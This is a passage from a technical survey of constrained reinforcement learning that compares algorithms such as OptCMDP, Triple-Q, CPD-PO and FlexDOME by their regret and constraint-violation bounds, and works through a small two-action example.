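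Another proof deals with the learner computing its transition estimates and planned values from the same data. In ordinary backward planning, once the visit counts for each state and action are fixed, the planned value of the later steps does not depend on the estimated transitions at the current step. The errors at the current step then largely average out, so there is no need to multiply the worst case by H. A cost limit on the whole episode removes this independence, because the policy for the last step then depends on the estimated transitions at the first.

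Liu and colleagues penalise cost with a multiplier λ. For a fixed λ, the learner maximises reward minus λ times cost, an unconstrained problem that backward planning can solve. They round λ to a finite grid so that one confidence statement covers all its possible values, and they update the estimated transitions only when the visit count of some state-action pair doubles. With enough updates to λ and a fine enough grid, regret is of order √(SAH³T), which matches the lower bound for learning without constraints.

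The improvement has two drawbacks. The violation bound is of the same order, but it covers the signed sum, so episodes under the cost limit can offset violations in others, which OptCMDP's bound does not allow. The learner also has to find a good Lagrange multiplier before every episode. To return a policy within ε of the best reward and the cost limit, the analysis uses on the order of H⁴/ε⁴ multiplier updates per episode. For H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million rounds of backward planning, before constants.

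### Average reward over one long run

Some systems, such as queues and inventories, never restart. The learner then faces a single run of T steps rather than T episodes, and b limits the long-run average cost per step. The occupancy measure is simpler in this setting, with one entry q(s,a) for the long-run share of time spent in each state-action pair. The entries sum to 1, and the flow into each state equals the flow out of it. Planning in a known environment involves only SA unknowns.

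Learning is harder without resets, because the learner must find its own way out of a bad region. The bounds therefore depend on how easily it can move between states. In an ergodic CMDP, every policy keeps visiting every state. In a communicating CMDP, some policy leads from any state to any other, and the diameter D is the largest expected number of steps between two states, using the fastest policy for each pair. Weakly communicating CMDPs may also contain states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

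*Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy, 2024) compares the known results. The table leaves out logarithms. In it, M is the mixing time (roughly, how long a policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour), and w is the span, which measures how much the starting state matters and is at most D.

| Algorithm | Regret | Violation | Environments | Drawback |
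|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-UCRL | SA·T^(3/4) | 0 | Ergodic | Needs the transitions and a safe policy in advance |
| UCRL-CMDP | M√(SA)·T^(2/3) | Same as regret | Ergodic | Slow to compute |
| Chen, Jain and Luo, first method | w(S²AT²)^(1/3) | Same as regret | Weakly communicating | Needs w, slow to compute |
| Chen, Jain and Luo, second method | wS√(AT) | Same as regret | Weakly communicating | Needs w, no known polynomial-time solution |
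| CMDP-PSRL | MS√(AT) | Same as regret | Ergodic | Bound averages over a prior |
| PSConRL | DS√(AT) | Same as regret | Communicating | Bound averages over a prior |

The searches over plausible environments take a lot of computation. Provodin and colleagues estimate that UCRL-CMDP needs at least (S²A)⁴ operations for each new plan, or about 10¹² for 16 states and 4 actions. They ran it only on their smallest test, a 4-by-4 grid. The learner does not need to plan at every step, however. In *Markov Decision Processes with Long-Term Average Constraints* (2021), the number of planning phases is of order SA·log T, or roughly 2,000 for 20 states, 5 actions and a million steps. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) proves regret of order MS√(AT) for an optimistic algorithm with phases of this kind, and uses a more conservative policy to limit violations.

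### Sampling an environment instead of searching

CMDP-PSRL and PSConRL, the last two algorithms in the table, use posterior sampling. The learner starts with a prior distribution over possible transitions and updates it by Bayes' rule. At the start of each phase, it draws one environment from the current distribution and solves the ordinary linear program for it. The random draws provide the exploration. The bounds hold on average over environments drawn from the prior, which is weaker than a guarantee for every environment.

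The optimistic program always contains π⋆, but a sampled environment may have no policy that meets the limit. CMDP-PSRL then ignores the constraint for that phase, which works if every policy explores anyway. Provodin and colleagues use a two-state example to show how this fails otherwise. The first state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step, the second gives neither, and the action that leaves the first state succeeds with probability 0.9, which the learner does not know. They set the limit at 0.5275, about the lowest average cost any policy can achieve. Whenever the sampled probability is below 0.9, the program has no solution, and a learner that ignores the constraint stays in the first state, where it learns nothing about the action that leaves it. In simulation, this learner severely exceeded the limit, while PSConRL stayed close to it.

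When its program has no solution, the PSConRL learner heads for the state it has visited least. Provodin and colleagues prove that it needs at most about 2DS√(AT) such steps before it has tried every action often enough for the sampled programs to have solutions. Unlike OptCMDP, the proof assumes slack under the limit, and it holds only once T is of order (D/ρ)⁴S²A or more. With D = 10, ρ = 0.1, 20 states and 5 actions, that is 200 billion steps, before constants and logarithms. Their bound is still a factor of √(DS) above the lower bound √(DSAT), a gap that was also open for problems without constraints.

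The paper defines regret and violation by summing the positive part of the difference at each step, but its proof sums signed differences, and only the signed version can be right. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 in half of its steps and 0 in the rest meets a limit of 0.5 exactly, yet its positive parts average 0.25 per step, so its total violation under the paper's definition grows in proportion to T.

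Posterior sampling also works with episodes. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) plans against a limit tightened by an amount that varies from episode to episode. Estimation errors contribute regret of order H^1.5·S√(AT), a factor of √H below the rate of OptCMDP. This bound again holds only on average over the prior, and the tightened limit adds further terms to the regret.

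## Primal-dual learning and guarantees on signed sums

A learner can multiply the cost by a weight, subtract the result from the reward, and plan backwards as in an unconstrained problem, without a linear program. Primal-dual methods search for the right weight by adjusting it after each episode. This takes little computation, but the guarantees for the methods below cover only signed sums.

### The Lagrangian and the size of the price

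With one constraint, the Lagrangian of the CMDP is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − b),

where the dual variable λ ≥ 0 is the price per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, the policy that maximises L is the best policy for an unconstrained problem in which each step pays r − λc. Write D(λ) for this maximum. It is never below R(π⋆), because π⋆ keeps to the limit and so has L(π⋆, λ) ≥ R(π⋆). The dual problem is to find the price λ⋆ at which D is smallest.

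Strong duality means that D(λ⋆) equals R(π⋆). It holds because reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, which makes the CMDP a linear program. A linear program with an optimal solution has the same value as its dual. This argument needs randomised policies. If the learner in the two-action example could use only its two deterministic policies, the best permitted reward would be 0, but the smallest value of D would still be 0.5.

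The Slater margin limits the price. Let σ be the policy with the largest slack, ρ. Then

R(π⋆) = D(λ⋆) ≥ L(σ, λ⋆) = R(σ) + λ⋆ρ, so λ⋆ ≤ (R(π⋆) − R(σ))/ρ ≤ H/ρ.

With several constraints, the sum of their optimal Lagrange multipliers obeys the same bound. The bound grows as the slack shrinks and becomes infinite when the slack is zero, so dual methods assume positive slack, while OptCMDP does not. Below, Λ is an upper bound on λ⋆ that the learner knows.

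### Why the learner switches instead of mixing

In the two-action example, L is 0.25λ for the safe action and 1 − 0.25λ for the risky one. Both equal 0.5 at λ = 2. The bound above gives 0.5/0.25 = 2, so it is exact here. This λ is also the rate at which the best policy's reward rises with the cost allowance b. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.51 raises that reward from 0.5 to 0.52.

At λ = 2, every mixture of the two actions has the same L, including "always risky". At any other λ, one action is strictly better. A learner that always plays a best policy for the current λ therefore need not choose the half-and-half mixture, even if it is given λ⋆.

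Suppose the learner knows the rewards and costs, starts at λ = 0, and after each episode replaces λ with [λ + α(C(π) − b)]₊, where α is the step size. With α = 3, the first episodes go as follows.

| Episode | λ | Lead of the risky action (1 − 0.5λ) | Action | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Risky | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.625 | Risky | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | Risky | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.25 | −0.125 | Safe | 1.5 |
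| 5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | Risky | 2.25 |
| 6 | 2.25 | −0.125 | Safe | 1.5 |

From the third episode on, the learner keeps alternating. A smaller step keeps λ closer to 2 but does not stop the alternation. With T = 10,000, the step size that Efroni and colleagues use is 0.02. The learner then plays risky for 400 episodes while λ climbs to 2, and alternates for the other 9,600. Its signed violation is 100, all from the first 400 episodes, and its positive violation is 1,300. Over a million episodes, the signed violation is 1,000 and the positive violation is 125,500. The signed sum grows like √T, while the positive sum grows almost in proportion to T.

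The signed sum stays small because λ tracks it. Each update adds α(C(π) − b) to λ, and clipping λ at 0 can only raise it, so the signed violation is at most λ/α after any number of episodes. In this sum, an episode whose cost is below b cancels one whose cost is above b by the same amount.

### Two optimistic algorithms

In an unknown environment, the learner has to work with estimates. OptDual-CMDP, the first of two dual algorithms by Efroni and colleagues, repeats four steps:

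1. Compute optimistic rewards and costs and the set of plausible transitions, as OptCMDP does.
2. Find the policy and the plausible transitions that together maximise optimistic reward minus λ times optimistic cost. Backward planning can do this, since there is no separate constraint.
3. Replace λ by [λ + α(C̃ − b)]₊, where C̃ is the planned cost of the chosen policy and α = Λ/(H√T).
4. Play the policy for one episode and update the estimates.

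The second algorithm, OptPrimalDual-CMDP, avoids even the search over plausible transitions. It adds a bonus to the estimates, as OptCMDP-bonus does, and only evaluates the current policy under the observed transition frequencies, once for the reward and once for the cost. During this evaluation it truncates values that fall outside the possible range, which the linear program of OptCMDP-bonus could not do. Write Q(h,s,a) for the resulting estimate of reward minus λ times cost from step h onwards. The learner then changes its policy gradually, by the rule

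new π(a | h,s) is proportional to π(a | h,s) · exp(η · Q(h,s,a)),

with a small step size η of order 1/(H(1 + Λ)√T). It updates λ as before but also caps it at Λ. Without the cap, λ and therefore Q could grow without limit, and the analysis of the policy update needs Q to be bounded.

The cap Λ must not be too low either. Efroni and colleagues set it to the reward gap divided by the slack, which is the bound on λ⋆ derived above, but a lemma in their proof requires at least 2λ⋆. In the two-action example, their cap is exactly 2, and for λ ≤ 2 the risky action never scores below the safe one, so its probability starts at 0.5 and can only rise. With known rewards and costs, it settles at about 0.87, and the learner exceeds the limit by 0.18 in every later episode. Signed violation then grows in proportion to T, contrary to the theorem. Doubling Λ fixes this because the probability then swings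 between about 0.27 and 0.73, and the amounts above and below the limit roughly cancel.

### How the two regrets add up

The proof treats learning as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses λ. In OptDual-CMDP, the policy player picks the best response to λₜ in an optimistic model, so when the confidence sets hold,

R(π⋆) ≤ R(π⋆) + λₜ(b − C(π⋆)) ≤ R̃ₜ + λₜ(b − C̃ₜ),

where R̃ₜ and C̃ₜ are the planned reward and cost. The other player follows a gradient method, whose standard guarantee compares it with any fixed price λ ≥ 0:

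Σₜ (λ − λₜ)(C̃ₜ − b) ≤ λ²/(2α) + αH²T/2.

Adding the two inequalities over all episodes removes λₜ. Replacing planned values by true ones then costs E for the reward and λE for the cost, where E is the sum of estimation errors from the analysis of OptCMDP, of order H²√(SNAT). The result, up to logarithms, is

Regret(T) + λ · V(T) ≤ λ²/(2α) + αH²T/2 + (1 + λ)E for every λ ≥ 0.

Setting λ = 0 gives a regret of at most ΛH√T/2 + E. The bound depends on 1/ρ because Λ may have to be as large as H/ρ, which makes the first term H²√T/ρ, ignoring constants. For S = N = 20 and A = 5, again ignoring constants, this term exceeds the estimation term once ρ falls below about 0.022.

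For the violation, set λ = 2Λ. Strong duality limits how far negative the regret can be. No policy has L(π, λ⋆) above R(π⋆), so Regret(T) ≥ −λ⋆V(T). Whenever V(T) is positive, the left-hand side is then at least Λ · V(T), and dividing by Λ gives

V(T) ≤ 2.5H√T + (2 + 1/Λ)E.

This bound does not get worse as the Slater margin shrinks. The bound of Efroni and colleagues has a factor of 1/ρ, but their ρ is the upper limit on the dual variable, written Λ here, not the Slater margin.

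OptPrimalDual-CMDP has an extra regret term because its policy player takes small steps instead of playing the best response. The term is of order H²(1 + Λ)√T, or up to H³√T/ρ.

The combined inequality covers only signed sums because λ is fixed for the whole run and multiplies the total violation. Isolating the positive parts would require comparing with a multiplier that is high in unsafe episodes and 0 in safe ones, and the gradient method has no such guarantee. Efroni and colleagues believed that the weaker result was not an artefact of their analysis. The alternating learner is evidence for this, since its positive violation grows in proportion to T. Later methods damp the oscillation to obtain bounds on positive sums.

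### Planning for a stricter limit

A learner can remove a signed violation of order √T by planning for a limit of b − ε instead of b. The same analysis then bounds the sum of C(πₜ) − b + ε, which lowers the bound on V(T) by εT. Choosing ε of order 1/√T, with a large enough constant, brings the bound to 0.

Tightening the limit to b − ε reduces reward. A learner that plays σ with probability ε/ρ and π⋆ otherwise has an expected cost of at most b − ε and loses at most εH/ρ in reward per episode, so the best policy under the stricter limit loses no more than that. Over T episodes, the loss is of order H√T/ρ times the constant in ε, so regret still grows as √T, but with an extra factor of up to H/ρ.

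In the example, offsetting a signed violation of 100 over 10,000 episodes requires ε = 0.01. With a planning limit of 0.49, the learner plays risky for the first 385 episodes and then about 48 per cent of the time, or about 5,000 risky episodes in all. Its signed violation falls to 0 and its signed regret rises from −200 to 0, which matches the predicted loss of 2 units of reward per episode per unit of ε. Its positive violation is 1,250, against 1,300 without tightening, because the learner still plays the risky action outright about half the time.

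OptPess-PrimalDual, the second algorithm in the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues, tightens the cost limit by a margin that shrinks during the run and is roughly 5H²√(S³A · ln t)/√t in episode t. The learner estimates rewards and costs optimistically, and its only pessimism is this margin, which makes λ rise faster. Without the margin, the violation bound would be the sum of the estimation errors, about 8H²√(S³AT · ln T), and the final λ, whose growing part is about 8H²√T. The margins add up to about 10H²√(S³AT · ln T), which exceeds that sum for large T. The remaining bound is a constant from the early episodes, when the margin is too large for any policy to satisfy the stricter limit.

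The learner must know the expected cost of some strictly safe policy, though not the policy itself. If d is the slack of that policy, as it was for a baseline, the constant is of order H⁵S³A/d². For 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and d = 1, that is 4 billion before logarithmic factors, and the ordinary √T bound for OptCMDP is smaller until about 800 billion episodes. In the two-action example with δ = 0.05, the margin stays above 0.25 for about 14,500 episodes, so until then even "always safe" breaks the stricter limit.

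### Triple-Q

The algorithms so far estimate transition probabilities. A model-free algorithm stores only the estimated value of each action. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the first such method that has sublinear regret, needs no simulator and achieves what they call zero constraint violation. They named it Triple-Q after its three components: a table of estimated future rewards, a similar table for the constraint, and a "virtual queue" Z that plays the role of λ. In terms of costs, the learner takes the action with the largest

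Q_reward(h,s,a) − (Z/T^0.2) · Q_cost(h,s,a).

With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the two tables have 2,000 entries, against 20,000 transition probabilities.

The learner updates the tables after every step, but the queue only once per frame of T^0.6 episodes. For a million episodes, that makes about 250 frames of 4,000 episodes each. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) describes this as a two-time-scale design. The tables need time to learn the values for one price before the price changes, but a price that changes too slowly leaves the learner with the wrong trade-off for longer. At the end of a frame, the learner sets

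Z ← [Z + (average estimated cost in the frame) − b + ε]₊,

where ε is a tightening margin of order H³√(SA)/T^0.2, up to logarithms. It also resets its visit counts, so that old data do not dominate the values for the new price.

The regret is of order T^0.8, so halving the average regret per episode takes 32 times as many episodes, compared with 4 times as many for a method with √T regret. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model-free method could do better, and according to its title, the 2023 paper presents a regret-optimal one.

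Triple-Q can be run without knowing ρ, but its violation guarantee holds only when T is large enough that ε ≤ ρ/2 and T > e^(1/ρ). With the published constants, the first condition requires about 10⁴⁰ episodes in the two-action example. No run can be that long, so the theorem is an asymptotic result and doesn't guarantee safety in an actual run.

The table lists the bounds for the four online algorithms, without logarithms and terms that do not grow with T.

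| Algorithm | Regret | Signed violation | Assumption about slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptDual-CMDP | H²√(SNAT) + ΛH√T | Order √T | Known Λ |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | H²√(SNAT) + H²(1 + Λ)√T | Order √T | Known Λ, at least 2λ⋆ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | H³√(S³AT)/d | Constant | Known cost of a strictly safe policy |
| Triple-Q | H⁴√(SA) · T^0.8/ρ | At most 0 for very large T | ρ > 0, value not needed |

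The "zero constraint violation" of Triple-Q refers to the signed sum, so the alternating learner would satisfy it, although half of its episodes are unsafe. The "bounded constraint violation" of OptPess-PrimalDual is also signed. Liu and colleagues define it as [Σₜ (C(πₜ) − b)]₊, taking the positive part after summing. Neither paper bounds the positive violation of these two algorithms. Liu and colleagues' other algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts from a known safe policy and, with high probability, keeps every episode within the limit, so its positive violation is zero.

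### When only the returned policy has to be safe

"Zero violation" can also describe the policy that the learner returns at the end, as in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021). The paper assumes a generative model, so the learner samples from a simulator and does not risk violating constraints in real episodes. Rewards and costs are discounted over an infinite horizon.

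The CSPDA algorithm tightens each constraint by a fixed amount κ and writes the Lagrangian over occupancy measures, with a second set of dual variables for the conditions that define a valid occupancy measure. In each round, it samples a state and an action, draws the next state from the simulator, and uses it to take a small gradient step on all the variables. It returns the average of the occupancy measures across rounds.

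Cancellation does no harm here, because the returned policy has the average cost of all the rounds, like a mixture of past policies.

CSPDA needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to return a policy that satisfies the constraints and has a reward within ε of the best. Bai and colleagues compare this with 1/ε⁵ for Triple-Q, whose average regret of T^(−0.2) falls to ε only when T reaches 1/ε⁵. For ε = 0.1, these rates give 100 and 100,000 samples, ignoring constants and the factors for states and actions. However, CSPDA can query any state directly, while Triple-Q has to reach each state by acting in the environment.

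## Guarantees without error cancellation

Efroni and colleagues proved √T bounds on positive regret and positive violation only for their linear-programming algorithms. They left open whether a dual or primal-dual method could achieve the same bounds, which matters in practice because most deep safe-learning systems use primal-dual updates. Since 2023, several papers have shown that such methods can, but each had to change the learning rule because a sharper proof for the old rule would not have been enough.

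### Why the average converges while the policy circles

Suppose the learner in the two-action example knows the rewards and costs and uses the exponential policy update, with the same small step size η for the policy and for λ. In each episode, the log-odds of the risky action, ln(x/(1 − x)), change by η(1 − 0.5λ), and λ changes by η(0.5x − 0.25). λ therefore rises while the cost is above the limit. When the cost falls back to the limit, λ is well above 2, so the learner keeps reducing the probability of the risky action. The same overshoot then happens in the opposite direction.

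Now measure the distance from the optimum by

Φ = KL + ½(λ − 2)².

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best policy and the current one, which measures how far apart they are. In this example it equals −½ ln(4x(1 − x)). For small η, KL changes at the rate η(x − 0.5)(1 − 0.5λ) and the second term changes at the opposite rate, so Φ stays constant and the learner circles the optimum without getting closer. If it starts at x = 0.5 and λ = 0, then Φ = 2, λ swings between 0 and 4, and x swings between 0.005 and 0.995.

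λ accumulates the signed violation and returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so the average cost over the cycle is exactly b. The same argument applied to the log-odds shows that the average λ is exactly 2. The mixture of all past policies is therefore optimal, although the learner spends little time near the optimal policy.

Each turn takes about 38/η episodes and adds 4/η to the positive violation, because λ must rise from 0 to 4 while the cost is above the limit. The added violation averages about 0.1 per episode for any small η, and totals about 1,200 over 10,000 episodes with η = 0.01. A smaller step makes each turn take longer but does not narrow the swing. The unequal step sizes in the earlier run of OptPrimalDual-CMDP narrowed the swing but did not end it.

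### A quadratic penalty

The first answer came from Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, uses the augmented Lagrangian, an old device from constrained optimisation. For a known environment with one constraint, the learner picks the policy that maximises

R(π) − (1/2η) · [λ + η(C(π) − b)]₊²

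and then replaces λ by [λ + η(C(π) − b)]₊. An extra unit of cost now carries a price of λ + η(C(π) − b), which rises with the excess. The squared term bends the Lagrangian, which otherwise runs straight between any two policies, so a mixture can now be the single best choice.

In the example, the risky action stops being worthwhile when the marginal penalty reaches 2. With η = 10 and λ = 0, this happens at an excess of 0.2, so the learner plays the risky action with probability 0.9 in the first episode. The update then sets λ to 10 · 0.2 = 2. In the second episode the marginal penalty is already 2 at zero excess, so the learner plays the half-and-half mixture in that episode and every later one.

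An unknown environment is harder because the estimated problem changes in every episode, so the proof only gives a bound on λ that grows linearly with the episode count k. To keep the resulting errors small, the step size has to grow like k^2.5. With that schedule, the regret and violation sums, counting only positive terms, are both of order H²√(SNAT), the same rate as OptCMDP.

The method also needs a policy known to be strictly safe, and its slack d. The learner plays only this policy for a first phase of order NSAH⁴/d² episodes (when d is small enough for this term to dominate). This phase is needed because OptAug-CMDP chooses optimistic transitions to suit its own policy. Under those transitions, the safe policy might appear to break the limit, which would leave λ without a bound. With S = N = 20, A = 5, H = 10 and d = 1, the phase lasts on the order of 20 million episodes, ignoring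 logarithmic factors. It adds no violation, but it can reduce reward by as much as H per episode.

Computation is the other weak point. The squared term rules out solving the problem with one linear program or one pass of backward planning. OptAug-CMDP uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly replaces the curved objective with its tangent, solves the resulting unconstrained problem by backward planning, and moves part of the way toward the solution. With the step sizes and accuracies in the proof, the number of passes grows like k⁵, which is 10 billion by the hundredth episode after the safe phase, before factors for S, A and H. The linear program of OptCMDP almost certainly takes less computation, which removes the usual reason for preferring a Lagrangian method. Müller and colleagues list the computation needed for the inner problem and the need for a safe policy as open issues.

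### Damping the oscillation

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, the 2024 paper by Müller and colleagues, removes both requirements. It keeps the cheap primal-dual updates and adds a regularisation term to the Lagrangian:

R(π) − λ(C(π) − b) + τ(entropy of π + ½λ²).

Entropy is larger for more random policies, so the first addition discourages the learner from settling on a single action. The player who sets λ wants the whole expression to be small, so the second addition discourages high prices. The game now has a single solution, and the updates pull toward it. The learner adds −τ ln π(a | h,s) to the reward of each action, and the price update becomes

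λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(C(π) − b), kept between 0 and a cap.

The distance Φ to the regularised solution no longer stays constant. It is multiplied by about 1 − ητ in each episode, apart from errors due to the step size and the estimates. When Φ is small, the current policy is good, so this is a last-iterate guarantee, which also implies bounds on the positive sums.

However, the regularised solution is slightly wrong, because λ decays by ητλ in each episode and so stays constant only if the cost exceeds the limit by τλ. In the two-action example with η = τ = 0.01, the swings near the solution halve in size about every 7,000 episodes, and the learner settles at a cost 0.02 above the limit. Raising τ to 0.1 makes them halve every 700 episodes, but the learner then settles on playing risky 83 per cent of the time, which puts the cost 0.17 above the limit.

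This conflict makes the rate slow. The proof bounds the excess cost in an episode by H^1.5·√(2Φ), plus τ times the cap, plus a term proportional to 1/cap. The third term arises because, with several constraints, the proof requires room to raise each constraint's multiplier separately. The best compromise is τ = T^(−1/7) with the cap at (H/ρ)·T^(1/14), and the bound then falls like T^(−1/14). Summing over T episodes gives T^(13/14), or about T^0.93, for both positive sums. After a million episodes T^(−1/14) is still 0.37, and it reaches 0.1 only after 10¹⁴ episodes.

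Later work by Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, suggests that much of this slowness came from the proof. They study a closely related regularised method on a comparable problem with finitely many states. Their analysis lowers the bound on the number of episodes needed for the last policy to be within ε of both the best reward and the constraint limit, from order 1/ε¹⁴ to 1/ε⁶. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this is a reduction from 10¹⁴ episodes to 10⁶.

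### Oscillation in simulation

Müller and colleagues (2024) also tested whether cancellation happens in practice. They compared their regularised primal-dual and dual algorithms with the two unregularised algorithms of Efroni and colleagues. The environment had 5 states, 5 actions, 5 steps, one constraint, and random transitions unknown to the learner. They drew the rewards at random and set the constraint signal to one minus the reward plus a little noise, so that high-reward actions tended to be unsafe. Without this conflict, a random constraint is usually easy to satisfy and the algorithms do not oscillate.

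Each algorithm ran for 4,000 episodes with six parameter settings, and the authors reported the setting with the lowest positive regret, averaged over five runs. The unregularised algorithms kept swinging above and below the limit until the end, while the swings of the regularised ones died down. The unregularised algorithms did better on signed sums, but the regularised ones did better on positive sums. A larger step size made the unregularised algorithms swing faster but did not make the swings smaller, as the calculation with Φ predicts.

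The authors conclude that the positive regret of the unregularised methods grows linearly. They infer this from the persistent swings, since the regret curves alone might look sublinear over 4,000 episodes. The two-action calculation supports the inference. The experiments provide less evidence about the T^0.93 theorem, because the authors tuned the step size and τ by hand. They found that the benefit takes many episodes to appear with the theorem's values.

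### A price with two values

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, obtain √T bounds on the sums of the positive parts of both regret and violation, without regularisation. Their algorithm, CPD-PO, sets the multiplier λ after each episode without using its earlier values. The learner estimates the cost of the policy it has just played, using optimistic costs, then sets λ to 0 if the estimate is within the limit and to (H + 1)/ρ otherwise. With several constraints, each has its own two-valued multiplier.

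The size of the upper value comes from the earlier bound, by which a policy that exceeds the limit by v earns at most Hv/ρ more than π⋆. If it pays (H + 1)v/ρ for the excess, its net score is below R(π⋆) by at least v/ρ. A policy within the limit pays nothing and cannot beat π⋆ either. Apart from estimation errors, then,

L(πₜ, λₜ) ≤ R(π⋆) ≤ L(π⋆, λₜ) in every episode.

Each term L(π⋆, λₜ) − L(πₜ, λₜ) is at least 0, so the terms cannot cancel. If a learner keeps their sum of order √T while seeing each λₜ only after choosing πₜ, it also bounds the positive regret. The spare v/ρ in each unsafe episode bounds the positive violation too. CPD-PO gets the √T bound on the sum from an existing algorithm for environments whose rewards may change arbitrarily. That algorithm updates the policy state by state, without solving a program over occupancy measures.

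In the two-action example, the upper value of the multiplier is 2/0.25 = 8. A policy's score is x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − 3x beyond it, so the score peaks at the best permitted policy, x = 0.5. With known costs and a plain exponential update with η = 0.01, the learner slightly exceeds x = 0.5 in one episode out of four. Its positive violation after 10,000 episodes is about 3, compared with 1,200 for the circling learner with the same step size.

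With one constraint, CPD-PO's positive regret is of order H⁴S√(AT)/ρ, after converting the paper's state count, which counts the same state separately at each step, to S. Its positive violation has the same order without the factor 1/ρ. These bounds are larger than OptCMDP's by a factor of at least H², or 100 for H = 10, but CPD-PO needs much less computation. The learner must also know ρ or a lower bound on it. Using a lower bound increases the regret. An overestimate can make the penalty too small for the proof to hold. CPD-PO has no guarantee for its last policy.

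OMDPD, the algorithm in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025), returns to optimising over occupancy measures, which removes any dependence on ρ. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* also achieves √T bounds without requiring slack.

### Margins that shrink over time

Zuo, Wang and He return to regularisation and ask for more, namely a positive violation that hardly grows with T and a guarantee for the last policy. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, lets the step size and τ decline during the run, as t^(−5/6) and t^(−1/6), and plans for a limit of b − εₜ, where the safety margin εₜ also declines as t^(−1/6), up to a logarithm. After an initial phase, the excess cost in episode t is at most

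[H^1.5·√(2Φₜ) + (4H/ρ)τₜ − εₜ]₊.

The first term accounts for the remaining oscillation and the estimation errors, and the second for the bias of regularisation. Both shrink at least as fast as t^(−1/6), so a margin of that order with a large enough constant covers them in every episode. OptPess-PrimalDual also plans with a shrinking margin, but its margins only have to offset the total violation, and its policy may keep oscillating. In FlexDOME, regularisation has to damp the oscillations before the margin can cover what remains. Severe oscillations returned in an ablation test without regularisation.

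The margin reduces reward by up to (H/ρ)εₜ per episode. This loss shrinks as t^(−1/6), so summing it over T episodes gives positive regret of order T^(5/6). Halving the average regret therefore takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with 4 times as many for a method with √T regret.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the length of the run and on how much harm exceeding the limit does. The bound on violation is constant, but the long initial phase makes it large. For 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, it exceeds the √T bound of OptCMDP until about 80 million episodes, ignoring constants and even with an unspecified factor in it set to 1. The margin is also very cautious. Under the published formula, with the same factor set to 1, it stays above 0.25 in the two-action example for more than a billion episodes. During that time no policy meets the tightened limit, and the learner mostly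 plays safe. In their experiments, Zuo, Wang and He multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵. FlexDOME then kept violations near zero in random environments with 20 states and gave up slightly more reward than the regularised algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues, whose positive sums are of order T^(6/7). These results are good evidence for the mechanism but little evidence for the theorem at realistic run lengths.

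Zuo, Wang and He cite an earlier algorithm that combines near-constant positive violation with signed regret of order √T, though without a guarantee for the last policy, so near-constant violation does not by itself require regret of order T^(5/6). They describe T^(5/6) as the best balance within their framework. They also state that order 1/ε⁴ episodes are enough for the last policy to have a reward within ε of the best and no violation. That figure seems to leave out the estimation errors, which in their main analysis shrink only as t^(−1/6) and would require order 1/ε⁶ episodes, the same exponent that Tran and colleagues obtain. The larger regret can be worth accepting for a system that will run one fixed policy after training and where exceeding a constraint does lasting harm. The √T methods have better bounds for a system that only needs to limit the number of unsafe episodes while it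 learns.

The table compares the algorithms by their dependence on T. RPD-OE is the regularised algorithm of Müller and colleagues (2024). Neither RPD-OE nor FlexDOME needs a safe policy, but the cap on λ in their theorems depends on ρ, so in practice the learner needs a lower bound on ρ.

| Algorithm | Type of sum | Regret | Violation | Work per episode | Knowledge required | Last policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
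| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Signed | √T | √T | Policy evaluation | Upper bound on λ⋆ | No guarantee |
| OptCMDP | Positive | √T | √T | Linear program with HS²A unknowns | None | No guarantee |
| OptAug-CMDP | Positive | √T | √T | Order k⁵ planning passes in episode k | Strictly safe policy and its slack | No guarantee |
| RPD-OE | Positive | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | Policy evaluation | Lower bound on ρ | Converges |
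| CPD-PO | Positive | √T | √T | Policy evaluation and state-by-state update | ρ or a lower bound | No guarantee |
| OMDPD | Positive | √T | √T | Optimisation over occupancy measures | None about slack | No guarantee |
| FlexDOME | Positive | T^(5/6) | Near-constant | Policy evaluation | Lower bound on ρ | Converges, with no violation |

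## Conservative exploration relative to a baseline's reward

A learner that replaces an existing system may need a floor under its reward instead of a ceiling on a separate cost. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its current revenue at any point. Their model is the multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and one step per round, whose actions are called arms. One arm is the baseline, with a known average reward μ₀. If m(t) is the average reward of the arm played in round t, the conservative constraint is

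m(1) + … + m(t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t for every t up to T.

Here α is the share of the baseline's reward that the learner may lose, 0.1 for the company.

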